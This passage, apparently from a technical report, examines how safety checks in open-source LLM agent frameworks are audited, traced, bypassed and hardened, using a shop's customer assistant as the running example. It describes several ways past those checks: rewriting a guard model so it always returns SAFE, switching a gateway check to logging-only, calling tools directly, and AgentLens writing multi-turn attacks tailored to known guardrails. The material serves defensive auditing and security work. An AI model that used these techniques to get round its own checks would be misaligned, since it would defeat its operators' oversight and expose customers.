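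| Retriever, document collection or number of passages | Harmful answers with the new passages in place; the guard model's verdicts, if it reads the passages |
| Guard model | Catch rate and false alarms by subject and language; whether the application understands the new verdicts |
| Guard model's prompt, threshold or position | Catch rate and false alarms on the same examples as before |

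## What open code lets an auditor establish

Suppose an insurer asks for proof that the guard model protects the shop's customers. An auditor can divide this into four questions:

1. Is the check in the code?
2. Is it connected, so that the framework will call it?
3. Did it run on this request?
4. Did it judge the text correctly?

An auditor has to answer these questions separately. LiteLLM's Bedrock connector, for instance, ran its check on every model answer but requested the rules meant for customers' messages, so it would pass the first three questions and fail the fourth.

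| Question | Source code | Deployed configuration | Traces | Behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in the code? | Yes | Yes, for checks declared there | Only if it ran | No |
| Is it connected? | Usually, for a known version | Partly: it shows what is switched on | Yes, for recorded paths | Yes, for tested paths |
| Did it run on this request? | No | No | Yes, if the trace is complete | No |
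| Did it judge correctly? | Only for simple rules | No | Only if someone judges the recorded text again | Gives an error rate on the test examples |

Even the first question can be hard to answer from source code. The monitoring company Datadog sells a safety check called AI Guard. According to Datadog's *Automatic Integrations*, the company's library attaches the check to LangChain without any change to the application's code, so an auditor who read only the shop's repository would not find it. Whoever controls the server can turn the check off for LangChain by setting the environment variable `DD_AI_GUARD_LANGCHAIN_ENABLED` to `false`, an option Datadog added in August 2026. Datadog notes that even when AI Guard is on, it doesn't evaluate streamed responses from LangChain.

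Code can also look correct but have no effect. Datadog's release notes for a May 2026 version, *pypi ddtrace 4.9.0*, describe a conflict with Strands, Amazon's agent framework. If a program imported Strands and Datadog's automatic setup in the same file, the Strands hooks were "silently disabled". Judging by the description of the fix, the hooks were registered for one copy of an event type while the agent sent out another. An auditor would have seen the hooks in the source but needed a trace or a test to discover that they never ran.

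### Open frameworks and closed platforms

An outsider can test a closed platform by sending it messages, and can read its documentation and any audit reports the company shares. If the platform refuses a harmful message, the outsider can't easily tell whether the model, the provider's filter or the application stopped it. If it answers a harmless message, the safety check may have approved the message or may never have run.

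With an open framework, an auditor can read the code that runs between a request and its response. Anyone who reads the OpenAI Agents SDK can see that an agent may start before its input checks finish, so it could send an email before a check blocks the request. On a closed platform with the same design, a tester would see the refusal and would learn about the email only by looking in the recipient's inbox.

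An auditor with private access to a company's closed code can answer the same questions, but people without that access can't repeat the work. The shop's customers can read all of LangChain's code and still not know whether the shop installed a guard model.

### Agent Audit

Reading a large application by hand is slow, so researchers have built programs that search agent code for dangerous patterns. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, describe an open-source scanner for Python code and settings files. One of its four parts follows data from untrusted sources to dangerous operations. It would examine a tool like this one:

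```
@tool
def look_up_order(order_number):
    cursor.execute("SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = " + order_number)
```

The function pastes the order number into a database command, so a customer could change the command by getting the model to pass something else. Agent Audit treats the function's parameter as untrusted, traces its value to `cursor.execute`, and looks for a step that makes it safe along the way. Its other parts look for passwords and keys, read Model Context Protocol settings, and search for excessive permissions.

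Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score. The score starts at 0.90 for a finding inside a tool and 0.55 for one in an ordinary function, because a model can choose what to pass to a tool. Agent Audit marks findings that score 0.92 or more for immediate action, those from 0.60 as warnings and those from 0.30 as information, and it hides the rest. If it finds a safety step, it multiplies the score by 0.20, which would reduce this finding to 0.18 and hide it. Its list of safety steps includes `isinstance()`, which only tests a value's type, so a line confirming that the order number is text would apparently hide the flaw without fixing it.

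On a benchmark of 22 samples containing 42 known flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Of two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep found 10 and Bandit found 11, both with no false alarms. The figures for Bandit, however, add up to only 37 flaws. Zhang, Nian and Zhao built the benchmark themselves, and ten of the flaws are in Model Context Protocol settings, which Semgrep doesn't analyse. Part of Agent Audit's lead therefore comes from the choice of flaws.

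Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, so it would not trace the number if `look_up_order` passed it to a helper function that ran the command. The scanner checks JavaScript and TypeScript only by matching text patterns, and it never runs the agent.

### AgentLens

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, try to confirm each suspected flaw by running the agent. Their tool needs the source code, settings, prompts and a test environment with the agent's normal defences in place. It then works as follows:

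1. It maps the agent's components and the calls and data that connect them.
2. It marks weaknesses on the map, using public vulnerability databases and a language model that searches the code with ten sets of instructions.
3. It records the existing guardrails and the rules they apply.
4. It searches for paths from an entry point, such as a message or an uploaded file, to a sensitive operation, such as running a command.
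5. For each path, a language model writes an attack and a conversation of up to five turns that makes it look like part of an ordinary task.
6. It runs the conversation and looks for an actual violation, which human experts then review.

If time is short, an auditor can rank the paths by 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length, with both values scaled so that the largest is 1. Long paths rank lower because more can go wrong along them. Lv and colleagues tested every path, so the ranking did not affect their results.

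When run on five open-source coding agents (Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code), AgentLens produced 70 paths, 44 of which led to a confirmed flaw. It was also tested on 20 publicly known flaws in OpenClaw, another open agent, and compared with Agent Audit on two programs.

| | Agent Audit | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent | No | Yes |
| Known flaws found | 40 of 42, in its own benchmark | 15 of 20, in OpenClaw |
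| False alarms in that test | 6 | 0 |
| Confirmed flaws in Langflow | 0 | 11 |
| Confirmed flaws in Aider | 3 | 8 |
| Time | 0.87 seconds for 22,009 lines | About 40 minutes per agent |

The comparison on Langflow and Aider comes from AgentLens's developers, who had an interest in the outcome, but they checked both tools' findings by hand. In Langflow, for example, they found that Agent Audit had flagged dummy keys in test files as real credentials. Agent Audit's good results on small samples evidently don't carry over to every large application. It is still fast enough to run on every change, which would be impractical with a 40-minute audit.

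The OpenClaw flaws were public, so they may have been in the training data of Claude Opus 4.6, the language model behind AgentLens. But on its own the model found only 0, 2 and 2 of the 20 flaws in three attempts, so memorization probably doesn't explain the 15 that AgentLens found. In five repeated runs on Aider, AgentLens found 7 or 8 flaws each time. All five runs used the same map, so they don't show how much the results would vary if AgentLens rebuilt the map. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in the five agents, and other kinds of agent may give different results.

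### Whether these tools notice a missing check

Both tools mainly look for unsafe code. Agent Audit also reports some missing controls, such as authentication on tool servers and sandboxes for programs that run commands. But none of the rules described in the paper would detect that the shop had deleted its guard model, because Agent Audit has no list of the checks the shop is supposed to have.

AgentLens treats existing guardrails as obstacles on a path from an input to a sensitive operation. If the shop removed human approval, AgentLens might flag a new path by which a customer's message could make the assistant email a stranger. It probably wouldn't flag the removal of a filter for insulting answers, since an insult doesn't involve a sensitive operation.

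To find a missing check directly, someone has to state which checks are required. The shop could write its own rule:

```
required = [redact_personal_data, human_approval, guard_model]
for each call to create_agent in the code:
    for check in required:
        if check is not in the list of checks:
            report(check, file, line)
```

This would catch the deleted line in the shop's code. It would be less reliable if the program assembled the list while running, and it could wrongly report a check as missing when another library attaches it at start-up. It also couldn't show whether the check works.

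### What a record of a check should contain

Only a trace can show whether a check ran on a particular request. Datadog's *AI Guard* says that each evaluation adds a record with the content checked, the action returned and the reason. An auditor needs somewhat more. A full record for the shop's guard model might look like this:

```
request:      a81f
check:        guard_model, prompt version 7, Llama Guard 4
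text read:    final answer, 212 characters
status:       completed        # or: timed out, skipped, unreadable
verdict:      unsafe
action:       answer replaced  # or: none, monitoring only
check ended:  12:04:07.6
text sent:    12:04:07.7
```

Most of these fields help an auditor detect a failure described earlier. The status shows whether the check found the text clean or failed open. The action shows whether the check was only in monitoring mode. The two times show whether the check finished before the customer received the text. An auditor also needs to know which version of the check ran in order to repeat the judgement later.

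Shared field names would make it easier for auditors to search the records of different products. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, divides a trace into timed steps called spans. Its conventions for generative AI include names for the requested model, the number of tokens and the tool the model called. In late 2025 these conventions had no span type specifically for safety checks, and the project still labelled them as in development, so the names could change. Products use their own names for safety checks. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) mentions a field called `guardrail_response`, while Datadog creates spans called `ai_guard`, so an auditor has to write a separate search for blocked requests in each system.

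### Traces that disappear when a check blocks

Blocked requests, which an auditor most wants to see, may be missing from the record. On 10 June 2026, *fix blocked requests not appearing in APM and LLM Observability* (avara1986, 2026) proposed a correction to Datadog's Python library. When AI Guard blocked a request in LangGraph, the block worked but the library lost the whole trace.

The cause was a detail of Python's error handling. The library recorded each step of a LangGraph run roughly like this:

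```
span = start_span()
try:
    run the next step
except Exception:
    span.finish()      # also runs after a normal end (not shown)
```

Python's `except Exception` catches nearly all ordinary errors, but not the few that belong only to the broader category `BaseException`. AI Guard's blocking error was one of these, so the code never finished the span, and Datadog dropped the trace.

Datadog deliberately moved the error to the broader category in version 4.9.0. Developers often write `except Exception` around an agent's loop to keep it running, and that line could have caught the error and let the agent continue after a block. The change made blocking more reliable, but it probably also caused the loss of the traces, because Datadog's own recording code also used `except Exception`.

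The first version of the correction caught every `BaseException`. That would have marked normal events as errors, such as an application stopping partway through a stream. A later commit in the same proposal limited it to ordinary errors and AI Guard's blocks.

If the shop handled 10,000 requests in a week and AI Guard blocked 50, the auditor would find 9,950 traces, none showing a block, and might conclude that nobody had attacked the assistant or that the check didn't work. Comparing the number of traces with the web server's request count would reveal the 50 missing traces.

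Datadog fixed a similar problem with human approval in August 2026. If an application stopped reading LangGraph's stream when a run paused for a person's decision, the run's trace didn't appear. For the shop, the missing traces could be exactly those of runs in which the assistant tried to send an email.

A trace can also be missing because of its content or because someone chose to keep fewer traces. Datadog's *Releases* lists a fix for records that its servers rejected because their data was too deeply nested. It also introduces a setting that keeps only a chosen share of model activity records, though the default is to keep them all. Keeping one in ten is sensible for measuring speed, but an auditor looking for the request a customer complained about would then fail to find it nine times out of ten. The Datadog developer smola (2026) wrote that such sampling is "generally not acceptable"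 for AI Guard's own records, and proposed always keeping traces that contain one.

Logs can also overcount model calls. Until the August release, a single call to a Gemini model through LangChain could be recorded twice if both Datadog integrations were on. An auditor who expected one guard verdict per recorded call would have thought half the verdicts were missing, even if every call had one.

### Credentials in the logs

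A detailed trace also creates a second copy of sensitive data. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that the logs of custom safety checks could contain API keys and other credentials in plain text.

LiteLLM's gateway keeps each request's headers in memory while it handles the call, including the `Authorization` header, which holds the caller's key. The gateway also logs the result of each check. If a developer's check returned the whole request, LiteLLM logged all of it, including the headers. Returning the whole request is an easy mistake because a check that masks part of a message has to return the changed message.

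The keys could then appear in the gateway's spending logs, which some administrators can read, and in OpenTelemetry traces, which anyone with access to the monitoring system can read. LiteLLM rated the problem high severity and fixed it in version 1.82.3. It advised users with such checks to search their stored logs and replace any keys that might have been exposed. The report lists the duration as "Unknown".

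The faulty code tried to clean the result before logging it but did not remove the headers. A safer design would log only approved fields, such as the verdict and the reason, which would keep out secrets that nobody had anticipated. Similarly, if the shop's redaction check records the original text, the card numbers it keeps from the model provider will end up in the trace. The shop could instead store the text's length and the type of data found, but an auditor could not then judge the text again.

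### Lists of components

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the packages in an application with their versions. SPDX and CycloneDX are the two common formats. Manufacturers covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will have to produce an SBOM, and any developer can generate one automatically.

An SBOM is most useful for finding known bugs. If the shop's SBOM includes LiteLLM 1.82.3, the auditor knows that the gateway has the fix for exposed credentials but probably lacks the later fix for checks that didn't run on ordinary answers. Looking this up takes a minute and doesn't require access to the shop's code.

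A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists an application's packages but doesn't show how the application uses them. An application can include NeMo Guardrails and never call it. An SBOM may also miss local changes. When a Stable Diffusion user edited the installed library to disable its safety checker, the package kept its official name and version number, which many SBOM tools read. To find the edit, an auditor would have to compare the installed files with the published ones.

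CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI systems and datasets in 2024. For a downloaded model, the list can include a hash, a short code computed from the file, so an auditor can confirm which weights the shop is running. For a hosted model, the shop has no file to hash and can list only the name the provider gives it.

Prompts can go on the list in the same way if they are files in the repository. An auditor could see from a changed hash that someone had edited the instructions, but not whether the new ones are any good. Some applications, however, fetch their prompts while running. Datadog offers a service that chooses a prompt version by environment and can give different users different versions for comparison, so two customers writing to the shop at the same moment could get assistants with different instructions. A list made at build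 time can't show which version each customer got, so the trace has to record the prompt version for each request.

### Whether public code gets read

People found several of the bugs described earlier by using the software. These include CrewAI's hidden calls to OpenAI and the settings that the OpenAI Agents SDK dropped. The public code then helped people find and correct the causes. This evidence only partly supports the common argument that somebody will notice a flaw in open-source software because many people can read the code.

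Popularity doesn't guarantee careful review. Lv and colleagues examined five agents, each with more than 24,000 GitHub stars, and AgentLens found 44 flaws in them. People can star a project without reading its code, and those who do read it may miss the relevant part. A developer could have studied AI Guard's blocking error and found it well designed without looking at the tracing code that failed to catch it.

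Defenders of open code can reply that the public doesn't have to read all of it, as long as someone with the skill and a reason to look can do so without asking permission. Zhang, Zhang and Tan could study 409 framework bugs because the reports and fixes were public, and AgentLens needs source code to work. Closed products may contain just as many flaws that outsiders have no way to find. None of these studies compares open with closed frameworks, and counting known flaws can't show which kind has more, because the count rises with the effort people put into searching.

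Automated tools strengthen this reply, since a thorough search no longer takes a volunteer a month. AgentLens took about 40 minutes per agent. But attackers can use such tools too. AgentLens reads an agent's guardrails so that it can write messages that get past them, and it found fewer flaws in Aider when Lv and colleagues withheld this information. Publishing a filter's exact rules can therefore help attackers. Flaws in the framework itself still seem worth publishing, because a shop can't fix a hook that it doesn't know is broken. The shop has less reason to publish its own list of banned words, because its auditor can read the list privately and publishing it would mainly help people who want to avoid it.

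Public code also leaves out facts about a particular server. LiteLLM's repository contains the code that exposed credentials, and its history could probably show which versions were affected, but not which companies ran those versions with a custom check that returned the whole request, or who could read their logs. If the shop had a public repository, it would omit environment variables, prompts fetched at run time and edits to installed packages. To learn these details, an auditor needs access to the running server or has to trust a report from someone who has it.

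## Security flaws in the frameworks themselves

A vulnerability in the framework, meaning a bug that an attacker can exploit, can give the attacker control of the program that runs the safety checks. An auditor may find the shop's guard model in the code, the configuration and the traces, but the attacker may be able to change all three.

The shop's assistant runs as one process, meaning a running program with its own memory. To do its work, the process needs passwords, keys and customer data as well as the checks:

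| What the process holds | What someone who controls the process can do |
|---|---|
| Key for the model provider | Call the model without the input filter or redaction |
| Password for the email service | Send emails without human approval |
| Login for the order database | Read orders, including any card numbers |
| Stored conversations | Read them, or change what the model reads next |
| The list of checks | Delete a check or replace it with one that approves everything |

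An attacker who can run code inside the process can bypass the checks. A hook such as `wrap_tool_call` runs only when the framework makes the tool call, so the attacker's code can avoid it by calling the email function directly. To stay hidden, the attacker could instead leave the guard model in the list but make it return SAFE every time, and the traces would show a clean verdict for each answer.

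### The 529 vulnerabilities

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, studied vulnerabilities reported between January 2023 and October 2024 in open-source software for building and running language models. They searched GitHub for popular, active projects, then looked these up in public vulnerability databases, security companies' reports and huntr, a site that pays people for reporting flaws in AI software. After filtering, they had 597 distinct vulnerabilities. They read them all and kept 529, from 77 projects. Two of the researchers independently labelled a sample, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.65. After they clarified the guidelines, it was 0.91 on a second sample.

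| Class | Number | Share | What an attacker can typically do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 121 | 22.9% | Read or change files outside the intended folder |
| Injection | 91 | 17.2% | Get input treated as a command, a query or web-page code |
| Improper access control | 76 | 14.4% | Do things reserved for other users or administrators |
| Externally controlled references | 43 | 8.1% | Make the server contact an address of the attacker's choice |
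| Other conventional flaws | 100 | 18.9% | Various, including crashing the server |
| Specific to language models | 98 | 18.5% | See below |

The conventional flaws add up to 431, or 81.5 percent. Web developers have known about most of these types of flaw for decades, and safety checks offer almost no protection against them. A guard model scans only messages to and from the main model, so it would miss a web request that makes the server return its settings file.

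Of the 98 flaws specific to language models, 54 come from unsafely loading model files, prompt templates, datasets and similar resources. Another 24 occur when an application uses the model's output without validating it, for example as code or a database query. The remaining 20 are in distributed training and in platforms for managing model workflows. Some of these are ordinary access-control mistakes that Wang and colleagues count as specific to language models because of where they occur, so the 18.5 percent figure depends partly on the definition.

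The software this report mainly covers had 76 of the vulnerabilities, or 14 percent: 41 in agent frameworks, 21 in document-search frameworks, 10 in gateways and 4 in tool-calling plug-ins. Logging and operations tools had 124 across 11 projects, an average of about 11 per project, compared with 3.4 per agent framework. This should worry auditors who rely on such tools for their traces. But these are only reported flaws, and people look harder where there is a reward, so a low number may only mean that few people have looked.

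An earlier version of the study also examined fixes, which existed for 300 of the 529 vulnerabilities. Of these fixes, 24 (8 percent) were ineffective and led to 34 further vulnerabilities. The current version omits this analysis, so the figures should be read with some caution. One ineffective fix was for a LlamaIndex component that ran Python code written by the model. Like a banned-word filter, the first fix rejected code containing certain patterns, such as underscores in variable names, and someone later found a way to do the same damage without them.

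Wang and colleagues also searched the internet for servers running the projects in their study. They found 353,211, of which 63,243 responded. Langflow, the visual builder, accounted for 2,321 of the servers found, of which 987 responded. A server that responds may still require a login and have every fix installed. But if a stranger can open the Langflow canvas, they can delete the guardrail component from it. Langflow has also had serious flaws in its code, including the CSV agent flaw described earlier and the 11 that AgentLens confirmed.

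### Attacks that go through the model

Many vulnerabilities in AI software have nothing to do with a model's behaviour. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a flaw as LLM-in-the-loop only if exploiting it depends on the model doing something. This excludes a malicious model file that runs code while loading, because the damage is done before the model produces any output.

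Five researchers manually reviewed 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components. Only 41, or 1.4 percent, required the model to act. The researchers left out cases with too little evidence, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

| What the application does with the model's output | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Runs it as code or evaluates it as an expression | 20 |
| Runs it as a database query | 7 |
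| Lets it choose a tool or the tool's arguments | 7 |
| Displays it as web content | 4 |
| Parses it and passes it to other code | 3 |

These flaws are rare but severe. Of them, 51.2 percent were rated "critical", the highest severity level. That is a larger share than among other flaws in AI software or in software generally, though the paper's abstract and main text give different figures for the difference.

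Safety checks are more likely to catch these attacks, because the dangerous text passes through the model. An ordinary guard model may still not help much, because a database command that deletes a table contains no threats or insults. Limiting what the receiving code can do is more reliable. One of the flaws, in Langroid, let an attacker get the agent to write a malicious data expression that the framework then evaluated. Langroid's restriction on such expressions, described earlier, applies regardless of who wrote them.

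Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI tools could repair these flaws, using five repair agents with four models each. On average, the success rate was 10.8 percent lower than for conventional flaws, and 16 of the 20 combinations repaired nothing in at least one category. An average of 72.3 percent of the patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests, meaning they either stopped the attack but broke the feature, or kept the feature but left the flaw. This is understandable when the feature is running model-written code.

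### LangGraph's stored state

LangGraph saves an agent's state after each step with a component called a checkpointer, and developers can choose one for the database they use. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), a report from the security company Check Point, describes three flaws in this part of LangGraph.

The first was in the checkpointer for SQLite, a small database that runs inside the application. When an application searched an agent's history, the checkpointer pasted part of the search filter into the database query, much like the faulty order lookup in the section on auditing. An attacker who controlled the filter could make the query return a record they had written. The second flaw, in the code that turns stored records back into Python objects, let a record determine what code would run. Together, these two flaws let an attacker run any command on the server. The third was the same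 query mistake in the checkpointer for Redis, another database.

| Component | Fixed in | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite checkpointer | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 | 10 December 2025 |
| Redis checkpointer | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 | 20 February 2026 |
| Code that loads stored records | langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.1 | 5 March 2026 |

Porat also recommends LangGraph 1.0.10 or later. The Hacker News (2026) gives 1.0.1 as the fixed version for Redis, and 1.0.2 satisfies both accounts.

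Applications were at risk only if they ran LangGraph on their own servers with the SQLite or Redis checkpointer and let users control the filter for history searches. The shop would have been exposed if it let customers search their old conversations and passed the search fields straight to LangGraph. LangChain's managed service uses PostgreSQL and was not vulnerable.

Check Point says an attacker could get customer data, conversation history, language model keys, logins for customer-management systems and access to the internal network from an exposed server. This list roughly matches the table at the start of this section.

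The flaw in loading records had a severity score of only 6.8 out of 10, according to The Hacker News, because an attacker first needed a way to change the stored data. The SQLite flaw provided one. A team that installs only the highest-scored fixes may therefore leave one of the flaws in such a chain unpatched.

Check Point reported all three flaws to LangChain on 19 November 2025. LangChain fixed the SQLite flaw in three weeks, which was enough to break the chain, and fixed the loading code twelve weeks later. When Porat published the details in June 2026, applications that kept up with releases had been safe from the chain for six months, but those with pinned versions may still have been vulnerable.

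### LiteLLM's gateway

A gateway concentrates the risk because it holds the keys and runs the checks for every application in an organisation. On 13 October 2026, Check Point published details of two flaws in LiteLLM's gateway. According to Clubic's *LiteLLM : deux failles permettaient de voler des clés API d'IA*, LiteLLM had already fixed the first in version 1.83.0 and the second in version 1.83.9, released on 17 April.

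The first flaw was in LiteLLM's function for changing the gateway's configuration, which did not check that the caller was an administrator. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-35029* (2026), any logged-in user could change the configuration and environment variables, read files on the server, take over administrators' accounts and run code.

An attacker who wanted only unfiltered answers might not have needed to run any code. The configuration also defines the gateway's safety checks, so changing a check from `pre_call` to `logging_only` would presumably have been enough. The gateway would still have listed the check and logged its results, but it would not have blocked anything.

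The second flaw let anyone with a valid gateway key redirect some of the gateway's requests to another server and capture the model providers' keys. Someone with a stolen provider key can call the provider directly, which undermines the precaution of giving that key only to the gateway.

Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports about 3,900 requests from 73 addresses to LiteLLM's administration functions. Some attackers tried to read secret files through the first flaw, and others guessed default passwords.

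*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a report from the cloud security company Wiz, describes a scan of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that anyone on the internet could reach. About 295 of them (9.6 percent) accepted the default master key or required no login. LiteLLM used to give every visitor administrator access if no login was configured, but it has since changed that default.

Wiz also found that attackers could use one of LiteLLM's safety features to take full control of the machine it runs on. The feature lets administrators write their own checks in Python, which the gateway runs on its server. Only administrators could use it, but on those 295 servers anyone could act as an administrator.

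Obsidian Security found another route to the same feature. Its *Breaking LiteLLM* reports that code in a custom check could escape its sandbox. By combining this with two other flaws, an ordinary user could become an administrator and then run code on the server. Obsidian rated the combination 9.9 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Another flaw caused a login check in LiteLLM to fail open. LiteLLM can connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol, and this part of the gateway had its own login code. If LiteLLM did not recognise a caller's key, the code treated it as a key for another service and let the caller in. Shriki explains that the caller could then use any connected tools the organisation had made available to everyone. Wiz observed attackers exploiting this flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has added it to its list of actively exploited flaws.

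| Flaw | Who could exploit it | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration function | Any logged-in user | 1.83.0 |
| Redirected requests | Anyone with a gateway key | 1.83.9 |
| Obsidian's combination of three flaws | Any ordinary user | 1.83.14-stable |
| Login for connected tools | Anyone who could reach the server | Available by September 2026 |
| Full control through custom checks (Wiz) | Administrators, or anyone where the default key worked | Available by September 2026 |

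An administrator who follows advice about one set of flaws may still be exposed to others. News reports in October recommended version 1.83.9 or later. A gateway on 1.83.9 would have been safe from the two flaws in the news but still open to Obsidian's combination, which was fixed in a release a few weeks later. The newest stable release is therefore the safest choice. SEC Consult's *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM*, an advisory on the configuration flaw, also recommends that security professionals review the whole product.

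### How replaceable parts affect the risk

Replaceable parts give attackers more places to get in. A connector or plug-in normally runs inside the application's process, with all the application's permissions. If the shop installs a small package to read one type of document, that package can also read the email password. Nobody can review all of LangChain's integrations with equal care.

Some files that look like data can contain code. In 28 of the vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues studied, software loaded model files in a format that can run code when opened. In another, the way LiteLLM processed a prompt template from a model's configuration file let the file run code on the server. A team that replaces its hosted model with a downloaded one therefore has to consider where the files came from as well as how the new model behaves. Wang and colleagues recommend using trusted sources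 or opening such files in a sandbox.

A transitive dependency is a package that another package installs for its own use, so the shop's developers may never have heard of it. Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* reports Check Point's warning that many AI platforms include LiteLLM, so it may be running where nobody deliberately installed it. The list of packages described in the previous section should show whether LiteLLM is installed, but not whether the shop is exposed, because the October flaws are in the gateway server. An application that uses LiteLLM only as a library, to translate calls to different models, may never start that server.

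A dependency can also become malicious, for example if someone steals a maintainer's password and publishes a new release under the package's usual name. That release would run inside every application that installed it, before any safety check had processed any text. Pinning packages to exact versions keeps applications from installing such a release automatically, but it also delays fixes. A reasonable compromise is to pin every package, including the indirect ones, and have a person or a tool review updates frequently.

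Replaceable parts can also limit the damage. LangGraph's query flaws were in the checkpointers for two databases, so applications with a different checkpointer did not have them. The shop could have switched to PostgreSQL and left its agent, tools and checks unchanged, although it would have had to move its stored conversations. LangChain publishes the checkpointers as separate packages, so in December 2025 a team could fix the SQLite flaw by updating one small package, without waiting for the later fix to the loading code or retesting a new version of the whole framework.

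This works only if the flaw is in the part being replaced. The checkpointers shared the code that loaded stored records, so changing the database would have made that flaw harder to reach but would not have removed it. Porat also found less serious query problems in the PostgreSQL checkpointer, and LangChain has since corrected them. Gateways are harder to replace than checkpointers because an administrator would have to rebuild and retest all the checks on the new one. The application itself can often switch from LiteLLM by changing an address if the new gateway also accepts requests in OpenAI's format.

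### Checks that survive a compromised agent

An attacker who takes over the agent's process may be able to bypass a check even if it runs on another server. The shop's guard model already runs on another server, so the attacker could not change its verdicts but could stop requesting them. To prevent this, the check has to be on the only route to whatever it protects, and the agent's process must not have the password for another route.

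Human approval shows the difference. At present, the agent's process has the email password and LangChain pauses the run until someone approves. The shop could move both the password and the approval to a separate email service:

```
agent process                     email service
(no email password)               (has the password)

submit a draft  ----------------> store the draft
                                  show the stored draft to staff
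                                  if approved: send the stored draft
```

An attacker who controls the agent can still submit drafts but can't send them. The service has to send the exact text that the member of staff read, because if the agent resubmitted the text after approval, an attacker could change it. The service also can't rely on the agent to report that somebody has approved a draft, because an attacker could fake that report.

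The other checks need similar changes:

| Check | Why it fails if an attacker controls the agent | What would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The attacker calls the model directly | A gateway that filters requests and is the only holder of the provider's key |
| Redaction | The attacker reads the original data | An order database that never gives the agent a full card number |
| Human approval | The attacker calls the email function | An email service that holds the password and waits for staff |
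| Guard model | The attacker sends text to the customer without asking it | A separate server that checks each answer before delivering it |

None of this works if the agent can change the other services. They should run under different accounts from the agent, and the agent's login should not permit changes to their settings. Preferably, they should also run on different machines, because an attacker with full rights on a machine can usually alter any program on it. The services should fail closed, because an attacker may try to crash them, and they should write their own logs, because the agent's traces can't be trusted after a compromise.

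Wiz found that an administrator of a LiteLLM gateway could use its pass-through routes to steal the server's cloud credentials, because LiteLLM does not restrict the addresses these routes can contact. LiteLLM's maintainers do not consider this a vulnerability and have not changed the behavior. Operators can reduce the risk by allowing the server to contact only the providers and services it needs, and by keeping the administration pages off the public internet.

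If the checks move to a gateway, an attacker who takes it over controls every check it runs, as the LiteLLM flaws show, so the shop should not rely on the gateway for everything. If the email service separately checks whether each email may be sent, a compromised gateway can produce a misleading draft but can't send it. Custom checks written in Python should run in a separate sandbox that has no access to the gateway's keys.

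These arrangements add services that need maintenance, cause some delay and can fail. They also can't stop an attacker from misusing what the agent is still allowed to do, such as reading the conversations that pass through it or submitting hundreds of plausible drafts in the hope that a tired employee approves one. An assistant that only answers questions from public help pages probably doesn't need them. For the shop, the sensible order is to move the email password and any refund function out of the agent's process first, then the full card numbers. The guard model can stay where it is unless a wrong answer could do comparable harm.

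## Testing that safety checks are present and working

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists principles for designing secure computer systems, two of which apply directly to safety checks. Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults mean the system refuses access unless a rule permits it, which is the opposite of what OpenAI Guardrails calls "Fail-Safe". Complete mediation is hard to achieve, and Smith, in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012), judged that it had "failed to thrive" in practice.

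For the shop's assistant, complete mediation means that all text must pass a check before it reaches the model, a tool or the customer. OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. This makes complete mediation easier, because one check on the refund function covers every agent that can call it.

Refusal by default also applies to tools. LangChain's human-approval check would presumably let a tool run without approval if a developer added it later and forgot to list it. The shop can reverse the list:

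```
no_approval_needed = [look_up_order, search_help_pages]

before each tool call:
    if tool is not in no_approval_needed:
        wait for a person to approve
```

If a developer forgets to list a harmless tool, staff get an unnecessary approval request and will soon complain. For agents that do security work, OpenAI also recommends giving a separate reviewer the exact proposed action and blocking it if the review times out.

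### A procedure in six steps

To find out whether its checks meet these principles, the shop can:

1. declare the required checks in one file;
2. refuse to start the assistant if any of them is missing;
3. fix the versions of the framework, the model and the guard model;
4. send known test inputs along every path;
5. disable each check on purpose and confirm that the assistant fails as intended;
6. raise an alert when a check runs less often than it should.

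The first three steps take effect whenever the assistant starts. The shop should repeat steps 4 and 5 before each release, and step 6 continues for as long as the assistant has customers.

### The start-up test

The file of required checks could look like this:

```
checks:
  input_filter:    reads the latest customer message
  redaction:       card numbers, in messages, tool results and answers
  human_approval:  send_email
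  guard_model:     reads the final answer
versions:
  langchain:       1.3.2
  main_model:      provider-a/model-x-2026-09-01
  guard_model:     llama-guard-4
```

When the program starts, it compares the agent it has built with the file:

```
function start():
    agent = build_agent()
    required = read("required_checks")

    for check in required.checks:
        installed = find(check.name, agent.checks)
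        if installed is missing:
            stop("Missing check: " + check.name)
        if installed.settings != check.settings:
            stop("Wrong settings: " + check.name)

    for part in required.versions:
        if version_in_use(part.name) != part.version:
            stop("Wrong version: " + part.name)

    accept_requests(agent)
```

This test would stop the program if someone had commented out the guard model or changed the approval setting for `send_email` to `False`. A developer can still remove a check but must also edit the file, and the shop can require a second person to approve changes to that file. If the assistant has several agents, the program should run the test on each one.

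It is easy to keep packages and downloaded models at a fixed version. But the provider of a hosted model may change what runs under the same name, so the shop should use a dated version if the provider offers one and otherwise repeat the tests on a schedule.

The start-up test compares names, settings and versions, so a guard model that returns SAFE for every input would pass. The shop has to send text through the assistant to find that fault.

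### Twelve paths through the assistant

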